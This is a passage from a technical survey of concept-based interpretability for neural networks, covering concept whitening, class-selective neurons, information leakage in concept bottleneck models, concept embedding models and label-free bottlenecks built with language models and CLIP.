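| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

For 14 concepts, whitened axes generally scored higher than the best single filter of a standard network and two kinds of fitted direction, one of them concept activation vectors. The comparison is somewhat biased towards whitening, because the whitened axes were trained on a task closer to the test, which was to separate one kind of cropped object from others. They were trained on seven kinds of cropped object together, while the fitted directions were trained to separate cropped objects from random scenes.

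The name "purity" also overstates what this measure shows. A high AUC shows that airplanes rank above other objects on the airplane axis, but the axis may still contain information about beds, for instance in small differences among its low values.

### Similarity between concepts

To test whether concepts really overlap in ordinary networks, Chen and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between pictures of different objects and divided it by the similarity between pictures of the same object. A ratio near 1 means that an airplane and a bed are about as similar as two airplanes. All three networks were versions of ResNet18, measured at the 16th layer:

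| Network | Similarity between different objects | Ratio to similarity within an object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| With an auxiliary concept loss | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| With concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The auxiliary loss trained the first few axes to classify the concepts, which made them concept units like those described in the first section. But the network's concepts were nearly as close together as the standard network's. Chen and colleagues conclude that a network can tell concepts apart without representing them at right angles, and that whitening is therefore essential.

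The measure covers all 512 of the layer's axes, though. The concept loss acted on only a handful of them, while whitening acts on all of them, so it isn't surprising that only whitening changed the overall similarity. The result doesn't show that the concept units in the middle row were worse at representing their own concepts. A purity score would have tested that, but the purity comparison didn't include those units. The low similarity in the whitened layer is also partly automatic. Dividing 0.05 by 0.35 suggests that even two pictures of the same object have a similarity of only about 0.14 there, compared with about 0.79 in the standard network.

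### Whether the network uses the axes

To test whether the later layers use an aligned axis, Chen and colleagues ran a version of a removal test. They shuffled the values on that axis among the test pictures and divided the loss after shuffling by the loss before. A score of 1 means that shuffling made no difference to the loss. If shuffling the "airplane" axis raised the loss for airfields from 0.5 to 0.8 (invented figures), the score would be 1.6. They found that the "airplane" axis mattered for recognising airfields but not for bedrooms, which is evidence that the later layers use some of the named axes. A score near 1 is harder to interpret, because the network may get the same concept from other axes.

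The concept whitening experiments didn't include correcting a concept, and it is unclear what value a user would enter, because the objective pushes pictures of airplanes as far along the airplane axis as it can without defining a value for "present" or "absent". Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with raw scores in their bird models.

A case study on 9,058 pictures of skin lesions shows that much of the information a classifier uses can remain on the unnamed axes. The task was to detect malignant lesions, and the two concepts were "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across". Balanced accuracy, which counts malignant and harmless lesions equally, was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without it. The age axis was purer than the directions from other methods, but shuffling its values made almost no difference to the diagnosis. The size axis mattered more than about three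 quarters of the 512 axes.

The most important axis had no assigned concept, so someone who looked only at the two named axes would have missed what may be the network's main evidence. In the pictures that activated it most, this axis seemed to respond to the lesions' borders, and an irregular border is a well-known sign of melanoma. Chen and colleagues suggest giving irregular borders their own axis, but they couldn't check this interpretation because the dataset had no labels for such borders.

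### Class-selective neurons

Also in 2020, two researchers at Facebook published results that seem to count against giving neurons simple meanings. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A neuron with an average activation of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then trained image networks to minimise

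task loss − α × average selectivity

so a positive α makes neurons more selective and a negative α makes them less so.

For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a small set of everyday images, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Every positive value tested reduced accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5. For a second network, on a simpler dataset, cutting its selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

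Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the low-selectivity networks had only rotated the class information off single neurons, as Bau and colleagues did deliberately. They searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum selectivity also fell, so the training had done more than rotate the information.

The finding doesn't contradict the scene results, because the two interventions are very different. Leavitt and Morcos changed the weights to alter how every neuron outside the output layer responded. A neuron that responds to only one class is less useful for telling the other classes apart. Concept whitening assigns concepts to a few axes in one layer and only rotates them, so the layer can represent as much as before. Its concepts also differ from the classes, so an "airplane" axis can help identify both airfields and hangars. The finding is more relevant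 to concept losses that act strongly on many units.

The effect of changing selectivity also depends on when in training it is done. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, followed ResNet-50 through training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs, then fell in all but the last group of layers. Strongly suppressing it in the early and middle layers from the start did lasting damage, but suppressing it from the second epoch onwards had little effect. Increasing it in the early epochs didn't help. Concept whitening usually starts from a trained network, so it avoids this sensitive period.

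Facebook AI (2020) reported that less selective networks also handled blur and noise better but were easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images. It recommended studying how large groups of neurons work together instead of looking for "cat neurons".

### Independent tests and later versions

The independent test most critical of concept whitening used a stricter measure of purity. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) trained a flexible classifier to predict every concept from each concept unit, then compared the results with how well the true labels predict one another. If airplanes and beds occur independently, the label "airplane" predicts "bed" no better than guessing, an AUC of 0.5. If the airplane axis predicts "bed" with an AUC of 0.9, the axis also contains information about beds. On artificial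 data, mostly pictures of simple shapes, bottleneck units were the purest. Whitened axes were at least as impure as units from methods that use no concept labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had also found information about other concepts on whitened axes. This is probably because the concept labels only rotate the axes and never train the earlier layers to separate the concepts.

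Another difficulty is that many pictures show several concepts at once. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, point out that the original method relied on objects cropped from their surroundings, while a skin picture labelled "irregular streaks" usually contains other signs too. Their version first trains a separate classifier to locate each sign, then aligns the axis using only that region. The AUC for the diagnosis, in per cent, was:

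| Method | Derm7pt | SkinCon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 89.5 | 80.9 |
| Concept whitening | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| Concept whitening with located signs | 88.6 | 80.5 |
| Best of six other concept-based methods | 85.6 | 75.9 |

Plain concept whitening lowered performance by three points on the first dataset, so the claim that it doesn't hurt performance isn't always true. It still did better than the other concept-based methods, several of which use a bottleneck. The axes were much less reliable than those for cropped objects. Even with the signs located, they detected their concepts with an average AUC of only 77% to 78%.

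Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) applied concept whitening to crystals instead of images in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*. On 33,520 structures, a network with concept whitening classified layer stacking with 84.94% accuracy, compared with 85.58% for one with batch normalisation. In a second network, which predicted magnetism, the axes only partly matched the concepts. The best axes explained about 60% of the variation in simple electron counts and 40% to 50% of the variation in the strength of magnetic interactions. The electron counts also showed signs of overfitting.

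Forcing concept axes to be uncorrelated is questionable if the concepts are related. Chen and colleagues raise this problem with the example of airplanes and sky, and suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes that may correlate. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) instead adds a constraint that preserves the relation between a general concept and its subtypes, for 21 concepts. Work on language models suggests that the concern is justified. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested a method that whitens the activations before estimating a direction for each mathematical concept. The reported figures imply a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a concept and its parent, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated concepts. The directions gave almost no indication that one concept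 was a kind of the other.

Other researchers have used whitening without a separate rotation step. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to decorrelate concept units from a side channel, often whitening only partially because full whitening made training less stable. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) applies whitening to already trained CLIP models, which match pictures with text, and does not retrain them. The resulting axes corresponded to groups such as animals, vehicles and food, although some can remain partly mixed. Whitening can therefore also make a layer easier to read after training, but without retraining, the later layers don't learn to work with the new axes.

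## What else a concept unit carries

Whitened axes often contain information about concepts other than their own. This leakage also occurs in ordinary concept units, even accurate ones. If a "red wing" unit has a value of 0.8, an observer can't tell what else that value reflects, and changing it to 1 may erase information the rest of the network was using.

### Odd and even digits

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, leaving out all fours and fives. The network had two concept units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both units was "no" for every picture. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the values of the two units. Half of the digits were odd, so the second network should have been right 50% of the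 time if the units gave only the correct concept values, but it was right 69% of the time.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with threes and fours and got 67.3% accuracy. When they rounded the units' values to yes or no, accuracy fell to 50.5%. The extra information was therefore in how confident each yes or no was.

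### Distance from the boundary

A concept unit usually computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability. Suppose the "is a 4" unit computes 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 − 5 (with invented numbers). Pictures with a score of zero lie on the boundary between "four" and "not a four". Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the score of any other picture is its distance from that boundary, with a minus sign on the "not a four" side:

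| Digit | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Probability of "4" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.75 | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.02 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.01 | no |

The unit classifies all four pictures correctly. A 9 lies closer to the boundary than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. A second network can tell odd from even in these pictures without error by answering "odd" whenever the probability is above 0.05. Training on the concept labels pushes all four values towards zero but doesn't make them equal, and the second network can amplify the remaining differences. Real digits don't separate this neatly, so the accuracy was 69% rather than 100%.

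Mahinpei and colleagues checked that something like this was happening. They found the direction along which their pictures varied most, and could predict odd or even with 86% accuracy from a picture's position along it alone. The "is a 4" unit had a correlation of −0.72 with this position.

One might suspect that the effect depends on fours and fives being digits too, but it also occurs with meaningless concepts. In another experiment, the researchers used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values. They then predicted odd or even from either the true labels or the units' graded values:

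| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true labels | Accuracy from graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all the pixels reached 99%, so 100 meaningless units carried most of the useful information in the picture. High accuracy on the task is therefore poor evidence that the chosen concepts are relevant to it. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from a unit for "increased tremors". The unit's value may predict the disease very well even if tremors themselves barely predict it.

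The amount of leakage also depends on design details unrelated to the concepts. In a task with two input numbers and three concepts, the true concept labels allowed 74.5% accuracy. The units allowed 95.9% when they passed on raw scores and 89.5% when they passed on values squeezed between 0 and 1.

### Missing concepts

In the digit experiments, the units were not trained on the task, so the leakage was accidental. Joint training also adjusts the units to reduce the task error, which encourages leakage.

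To test this, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The task was to tell whether at least two were positive, and the concepts were "the first is positive", "the second is positive" and "the third is positive". They then trained a joint bottleneck with units for only the first two concepts.

A model given only the two true labels can determine the answer half of the time, when the labels agree. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third number, so the model has to guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75% and the best possible AUC is 0.875, and a network trained on the true labels reached exactly these figures. The bottleneck with two learned units reached an AUC of 0.999.

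The units still predicted their own concepts well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But each also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an uninformative unit. For example, when the first number is positive, its unit can output 0.7 if the third is negative and 0.9 if the third is positive. A reader would interpret both values as "yes", and both give a low concept loss.

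Two remedies didn't stop the leakage. With units for all three concepts, each unit still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67. When the researchers kept two named units and added a free neuron for whatever was missing, the free neuron didn't reliably represent the third concept, and the named units still predicted it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Putting more weight on the concept loss reduced the leakage but also lowered accuracy on the task.

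Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same pattern in the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained bottlenecks with just one of the ten clinical signs, tried each sign in turn, and compared the errors with those of a model that received the radiologists' value for that sign. Errors are in points on the 0-to-3 scale:

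| Model | One sign (range over the ten signs) | All ten signs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one unit, the joint bottleneck did almost as well as with ten, and far better than the clinical sign alone would allow. The unit was labeled as that sign but was mostly an estimate of the arthritis grade. This result used λ = 1, which Koh and colleagues had chosen for the x-rays, rather than the very small value that made corrections harmful. The other two schemes stayed close to what the sign alone allows.

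### Leakage between whitened axes

Leakage links concepts that should be separate, and making the units uncorrelated did not prevent it in a test by Mahinpei and colleagues. They used concept whitening, which rotates a layer's uncorrelated axes towards chosen concepts. The task was to tell whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, and they aligned two of the eight axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2". A small network trained on the output of any single axis could then identify ones, twos and threes, each with over 95% accuracy.

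This is partly because whitening removes only linear relationships. Each axis in an image network is also a map, with one value for each position in the picture. Chen and colleagues reduced this map to one number when they measured purity, while the small network used all of it. The final layer of the classifier in this experiment received only one average per axis, so the result shows what the maps contain, not what the classifier used. The final layer's weights were still misleading, because the axes for "is a 1" and "is a 2" had weights of 0.874 and 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

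### Where in the picture a unit gets its evidence

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to check whether individual units in their bird models depended on the relevant part of the bird. The highlighted area for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and the area for leg colour missed the legs. This happened in both the joint and the independent bottleneck, so training on the task wasn't the cause.

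A likely explanation is that the labels are the same for all birds of a species, so the concept loss doesn't reward using the legs in the image. A unit trained this way can correctly predict the leg colour of a bird whose legs are behind a branch, but it will probably be wrong about a bird whose legs have an unusual colour for its species. Saliency maps are unreliable, though, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may not suit bottlenecks.

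### Defining and measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that graded concept values ĉ provide about the answer y once the true concept values c are known:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits. In the parity experiment, the true labels are always "no" and half the digits are odd, so H(y | c) is 1 bit. A prediction that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty, so at least 0.11 bits leaked. If a unit's value depends only on its true label, the two entropies are equal and the leakage is zero.

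Other definitions compare total amounts of information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) says a unit has task leakage if it provides more information about the answer than its true label does, and inter-concept leakage if it provides more about another concept than its true label does. This comparison can miss extra information in an inaccurate unit, because the unit may also lose information about its own concept, and the loss can cancel out the gain.

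Researchers can only estimate these quantities for graded units, especially units made of several numbers, so they often use indirect tests. For example, they compare a model's accuracy with the accuracy that the true labels allow, or try to predict one concept from another concept's unit.

Park (2026) uses a more general test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. The test randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training pictures and retrains the model. The concepts still occur together in the same patterns, but the labels no longer have anything to do with the pictures, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of things with 892 concepts, guessing gives 1% accuracy. A bottleneck with yes-or-no units scored 1.0%, and a stochastic bottleneck, which also represents how concepts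 vary together, scored 5.0%. A model with graded units and machine-made labels scored 65.3%, about the same as with its real labels, so its accuracy hardly depended on the concepts.

The shuffled-label test measures how much other information a design can let through its concept units, but it requires retraining, so it doesn't measure what a finished model uses. Park's second test replaces all the concept values in a finished model with the true ones, which should raise accuracy if the model uses them as intended. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% with yes-or-no units and fell sharply in the model with machine-made labels.

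### Yes-or-no units

If the extra information comes from using graded values, rounding each value to yes or no should remove it. Lockhart and colleagues think this completely solves leakage, and Park's shuffled-label result for yes-or-no units fits that view. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because the true yes-or-no labels of their 100 random concepts predicted odd or even with 78% accuracy. That information is in the labels themselves, so it doesn't meet the formal definition of leakage, but the result shows that a long list of concepts can describe a picture in detail even if no single concept means anything.

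The cost of rounding depends on how complete the list is. With all 112 bird attributes, Park measured an accuracy of 67.3% with yes-or-no units and 67.5% with graded ones, and on CIFAR-100 the figures were 38.0% and 39.3%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo used shorter lists and found larger gaps. Their tasks were to name digits from coarse measurements of their shape, to name birds from 45 of the 112 attributes, and to predict whether intensive-care patients would survive from 18 concepts about organ failure:

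| Units | Digits | Birds | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 46.3% | 56.1% | 82.7% |
| Graded, sequential training | 52.3% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| Graded, joint training | 98.2% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| No bottleneck | 99.99% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The digit results for joint training are an extreme case of leakage. Thickness, width and slant are weak evidence of which digit an image shows, so a model that identifies 98% of the digits from units for these concepts must be getting most of its information through leakage. The units also predicted their own concepts less accurately than those in the other two bottlenecks (83% against 90%).

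Rounding also removes information about uncertainty, which people may want to keep. A value of 0.5 for "red wing" may mean that the wing is in shadow, and the rest of the network could take this into account. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty without the leakage. They ran the same picture through the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result to yes or no, and used the share of "yes" results as the unit's value. For a picture far from the boundary, nearly every run gives the same answer, so the value no longer shows its exact distance. Accuracy on the parity task stayed at 50.2%. On artificial data in which one of the two classes consisted of cases with an ambiguous concept, accuracy rose from 51.9% with plain rounding to 95.2%. Rounding each run matters, because averaging the unrounded values gave 64.9% on the parity task. The share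 of "yes" results is also graded, so some information about distance may still get through for pictures close to the boundary.

Park's own model keeps yes-or-no units and is meant to make up for the lost accuracy by learning typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes. It estimates how likely each combination is for a given picture. Suppose two combinations are equally likely. "Red wing" has a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and "black body" has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If a user confirms the red wing, the probabilities of the combinations change to 0.9 and 0.1. The overall probability of "black body" then rises from 0.5 to 0.74, although no one has checked it.

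This raised accuracy on the birds to 72.4%, and after five corrections it reached 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary bottleneck with yes-or-no units. In the shuffled-label test on CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy stayed at 1.0%. The bird data suit the method unusually well, because all birds of a species have identical labels and a few corrections quickly narrow down the combination of labels.

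A different approach keeps the values graded but adds a training penalty when the units carry too much information about the picture. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty substantially reduced leakage, even when a large share of the concepts was missing, and improved accuracy on both the concepts and the task.

### Finding leaks with decision trees

Rounding every unit is unnecessary if leakage affects only some decisions. Ragkousis and Parbhoo developed a way to find out which. It replaces the second stage of the bottleneck with a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question. It works in three steps:

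1. Train the tree on the true yes-or-no labels. Each endpoint then holds a group of pictures that the tree can't divide any further.
2. At each endpoint, train a small additional tree that may also use the graded values of the concepts on the path to that endpoint. The minimum group size stays the same, so if this tree finds a new division, the graded values must have made it possible.
3. Attach the additional trees to the first one, so that users can see which decisions depend on leakage.

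The information gained by a new division estimates the leakage at that point. Suppose an endpoint has 50 pictures of each of two species, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a picture's species. If a graded value divides the pictures into one group of 40 and 10 and another of 10 and 40, each group has 0.72 bits of uncertainty left, so the estimated leakage is 0.28 bits.

In one case, the available concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The additional tree separated them according to whether the network's predicted probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. This rule is readable, but it concerns the network's confidence rather than the bird, so knowing the bird's true breast pattern isn't enough to apply it.

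In a small test with three kinds of digit, the first tree had 15 endpoints, and graded values from sequential training extended three of them. The largest leak was 0.23 bits and raised accuracy at that endpoint from 45% to 58%. With joint training, the leak there was 0.97 bits and accuracy was 81%. In tests on the birds, leakage fell as Ragkousis and Parbhoo added concepts to the list.

The method reduces accuracy because graded values can only refine decisions that the yes-or-no labels have already shaped. On the birds, it was right 47.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for a tree with yes-or-no units and 55.6% for a tree that could use graded values from the start. Large merged trees are also hard to read. The estimate covers only the information that a tree of this kind can use, so a neural network in the same position might find more.

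### Concept embedding models

The methods so far try to remove or contain leakage. A concept embedding model makes room for it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept's single number with a vector. For concept i, the network computes two vectors from the picture, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent". A scoring function estimates from both vectors the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and the unit passes on their mixture:

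cᵢ = pᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) cᵢ⁻

The second stage, usually a single linear layer, receives the mixtures for all the concepts. The loss is the same as in a joint bottleneck, with the concept loss applied to the probabilities.

Suppose the probability of "red wing" is 0.1, the vector for "present" is (2, 1), and the vector for "absent" is (0, −1). The unit passes on 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (0, −1) = (0.2, −0.8). If a birder sees the red wing and sets the probability to 1, the unit passes on (2, 1). For another photograph, the vector for "present" might be (2, −3), because the network computes both vectors from the picture. The vector's second number can therefore carry information unrelated to red wings, and the birder's correction doesn't remove it.

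The second stage could learn to ignore the difference between "present" and "absent". To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use random interventions during training, which they call RandInt. For each concept, with some probability, the training program replaces pᵢ with the true label before it computes the mixture. The task error then adjusts only the vector that matches the label, so the "present" vector is trained on pictures that show the concept. RandInt also trains the second stage on corrected values.

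Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their models on the birds and on a celebrity-face task with 256 possible classes and only six concepts. Six yes-or-no answers have only 64 combinations, which is too few to distinguish 256 classes, so a model that is accurate on this task must use other information as well. They report that their models match or beat standard networks on accuracy and benefit more from corrections than ordinary bottlenecks do.

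The benefit from corrections seems to depend on RandInt. Park trained concept embedding models without it, and they were one to three percentage points more accurate than graded bottlenecks on three image tasks. But averaged over all stages of correction, the embedding model's accuracy on the birds was 87.5%, compared with 96.0% for a bottleneck with yes-or-no units.

These models also leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimated how much more information about the answer the units carried than the true concept labels did. In one training run each, a concept embedding model scored 0.098 and an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. A model that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts had the lowest score, 0.002, so a low score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts.

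Using a vector for each concept makes the model's answer harder to understand. Users see one probability per concept, but the second stage receives the whole vector, often of 16 numbers. Two photographs can both have a probability of 1 for "red wing" but produce different vectors, so red wings no longer have a fixed effect on the score for a species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues check the vectors by grouping similar ones and testing whether the pictures in each group share the same concept label. A high score on this test means that the vectors contain information about the concept, but they may also contain other information.

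### The case for leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will require. A model without leakage therefore lacks some of the information it needs. Developers have to choose between an inaccurate model and one that gets the missing information in some other way, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks they should choose the second.

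In this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the rest of the representation holds all the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack. The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept is in the part that a user overwrites when correcting it. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the loss the task loss computed after all concept values have been replaced with the true ones. This trains the network to give the right answer from the true values plus any other information it needs. RandInt has a similar effect.

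The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independent bottleneck, which leaks little, with a hybrid model that had the same 22 units and a side channel of 500 free neurons, trained with the extra loss term:

| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUROC for the concepts | 93.9% | 93.7% |

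Corrections also helped the hybrid model, and its average accuracy over all stages of correction was higher than the bottleneck's. Without the extra term or RandInt, several leaky models gained almost nothing from corrections on this short list, but they did gain from corrections on the complete list. Leakage can therefore prevent corrections from helping, but it doesn't always.

In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga left out the concept loss, so nothing directly trained the neurons to predict concepts. Instead, the program sometimes overwrote 22 neurons of an ordinary network with the true concept values during training. These neurons still learned to predict their concepts, with an average AUROC of 81%, and correcting their values improved the network's answers. They may have learned the concepts because networks tend towards simple solutions, and representing a concept where its true value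 sometimes appears is simpler than also representing it somewhere else.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species to see whether the hybrid model uses concepts the way a bottleneck does. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starts shared 4.5, and a hybrid model without the extra loss term shared 2.0 with the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the well-trained leaky model less interpretable.

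The comparison doesn't measure the side channel's total contribution. Five weights of 2 add up to 10, while 500 weights of 0.1 add up to 50, so the free neurons could dominate the answer without any of them ranking in the top five. The accuracies suggest that these neurons matter a great deal, since the hybrid model gets about 26 more photographs in every hundred right, though its concept units are no more accurate.

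Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Such a list can't fully explain the correct answer, but it does fully explain the model's answer, because the concept values alone determine what the model predicts. A bottleneck without leakage may be wrong more than half of the time, but a user can always trace an error to a wrong concept or to the rule that combines the concepts. With the hybrid model, the error may also come from one of 500 unnamed numbers. This traceability may be the whole reason to have named units in a safety case or an investigation of bias, but the hybrid model is clearly better for a birder who wants the right species and a rough idea of why.

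Localisation would help with part of this problem, because the side channel wouldn't also carry the named concepts. If it does carry them, setting "red wing" to zero doesn't show what the model would predict without a red wing. Espinosa Zarlenga considers localisation too difficult to train for directly, so the evidence for it is indirect, mainly that corrections work.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026) that the two conditions don't guarantee this either. For any amount of harm, they can construct a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and entering the true concept value increases the expected error by more than that amount. This happens because a correction changes the concept value but not the side channel, and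 the network may handle the new combination badly. Suppose a unit usually misses red wings in shadow, and a free neuron detects shadow. The network can learn that "no red wing, in shadow" often means a red-winged blackbird. Correcting the unit then produces "red wing, in shadow", a combination that was rare in training.

Training on fully corrected values covers this combination only if the user corrects every concept. People usually correct only a few, and with 22 concepts there are about 4.2 million possible sets to correct. Verghese and colleagues found that the extra loss term reduced the harm from complete corrections but not reliably from partial ones, and that incomplete concept lists were associated with more harm. They therefore added a second term that penalises any increase in the task loss as the program corrects more concepts. Together, the two terms made harmful corrections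 much rarer and less severe, without making the model less accurate on the concepts or the task.

Their definition of harm is an average over the data, so a correction that is safe by this standard can still turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular photo. That can also happen in a bottleneck with yes-or-no units whose second stage is a weighted sum, but there the user can calculate each correction's effect in advance.

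## Concepts chosen and labelled by other models

People supplied the concept labels for most of the models described so far, which restricted these models to small datasets or short lists of concepts. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has more than a million training pictures. Labelling them for the 4,505 concepts that one later model uses would take over 4.5 billion yes-or-no answers. This would cost about $180 million at the rate paid to online workers for labelling faces in 2009, which was a little under four cents per confirmed answer. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used other models for this work. A language model proposes the concepts, and a second model estimates how strongly each one is present in every example.

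### Probes as a working layer

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the cost by starting from a finished network and probes. For each concept, they compute a concept activation vector c, as Kim and colleagues did, from 50 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without. A new picture with activations h then has the concept value

(h · c) / (c · c)

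In the two-neuron example from the section on probes, the direction (1, −1) gives both red wings a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0. A weighted sum of the concept values, with as few non-zero weights as possible, replaces the network's last layer, and the earlier layers don't change. The example pictures can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label the training pictures. The concept units are probes, but the network's answer now depends on them.

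The method needs no example pictures if the network is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that give pictures and matching captions similar vectors. The vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers".

If the concepts aren't sufficient for the task, a hybrid version adds a remainder r, which it computes from all the activations:

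score = g(concept values) + r(h)

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit g first and keep it fixed while they fit r, so r only has to make up for what the concepts miss. The skin-lesion models in the table use just eight concepts:

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 170 concepts from labelled pictures (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 527 concepts from words (accuracy) | 70.1% | 60.0% | 69.1% |
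| Skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, second collection (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the eight concepts match the original network on both skin collections, but they are clearly worse on the second. They also checked whether the remainder overrides the concepts, and found that it mostly corrected wrong answers and left confident ones unchanged. But the remainder raises accuracy from 52% to 68%, so it still determines a large share of the answers.

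### A list from a language model

Someone still has to choose the concepts, and ConceptNet is a poor source for specialised tasks. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the whole process in four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3, a language model from 2020, about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, what people commonly see around it, and what larger category it belongs to. For "goldfish", the answers include "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail".
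2. Delete phrases of more than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name or to each other, and concepts for which CLIP gives no training picture a high score.
3. Let CLIP score every training picture for every remaining concept. Then fit a linear layer on top of a finished network so that each unit's values follow CLIP's scores for one concept, and drop the units that don't follow them closely enough.
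4. Fit a final layer that predicts the class from the units, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

For the third step, the program rescales a unit's values over all the pictures to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, does the same with CLIP's scores, and maximises

similarity = (q³ · p³) / (|q³| |p³|)

where q holds the unit's values, p holds CLIP's scores, and the cubes apply to each number separately. Cubing turns a value of 3 into 27 and a value of 0.5 into 0.125. The similarity therefore depends almost entirely on the pictures with the most extreme values.

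For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten classes, GPT-3 generated 177 concepts, and 142 remained after filtering. The filters removed "a cat" because it is a class, and "4 wheels" because "four wheels" was already on the list. They also removed "legs" and "long legs" because CLIP didn't detect them in the training pictures, although the classes include horses, deer and dogs. The filters can therefore remove a concept that the pictures show if CLIP fails to detect it.

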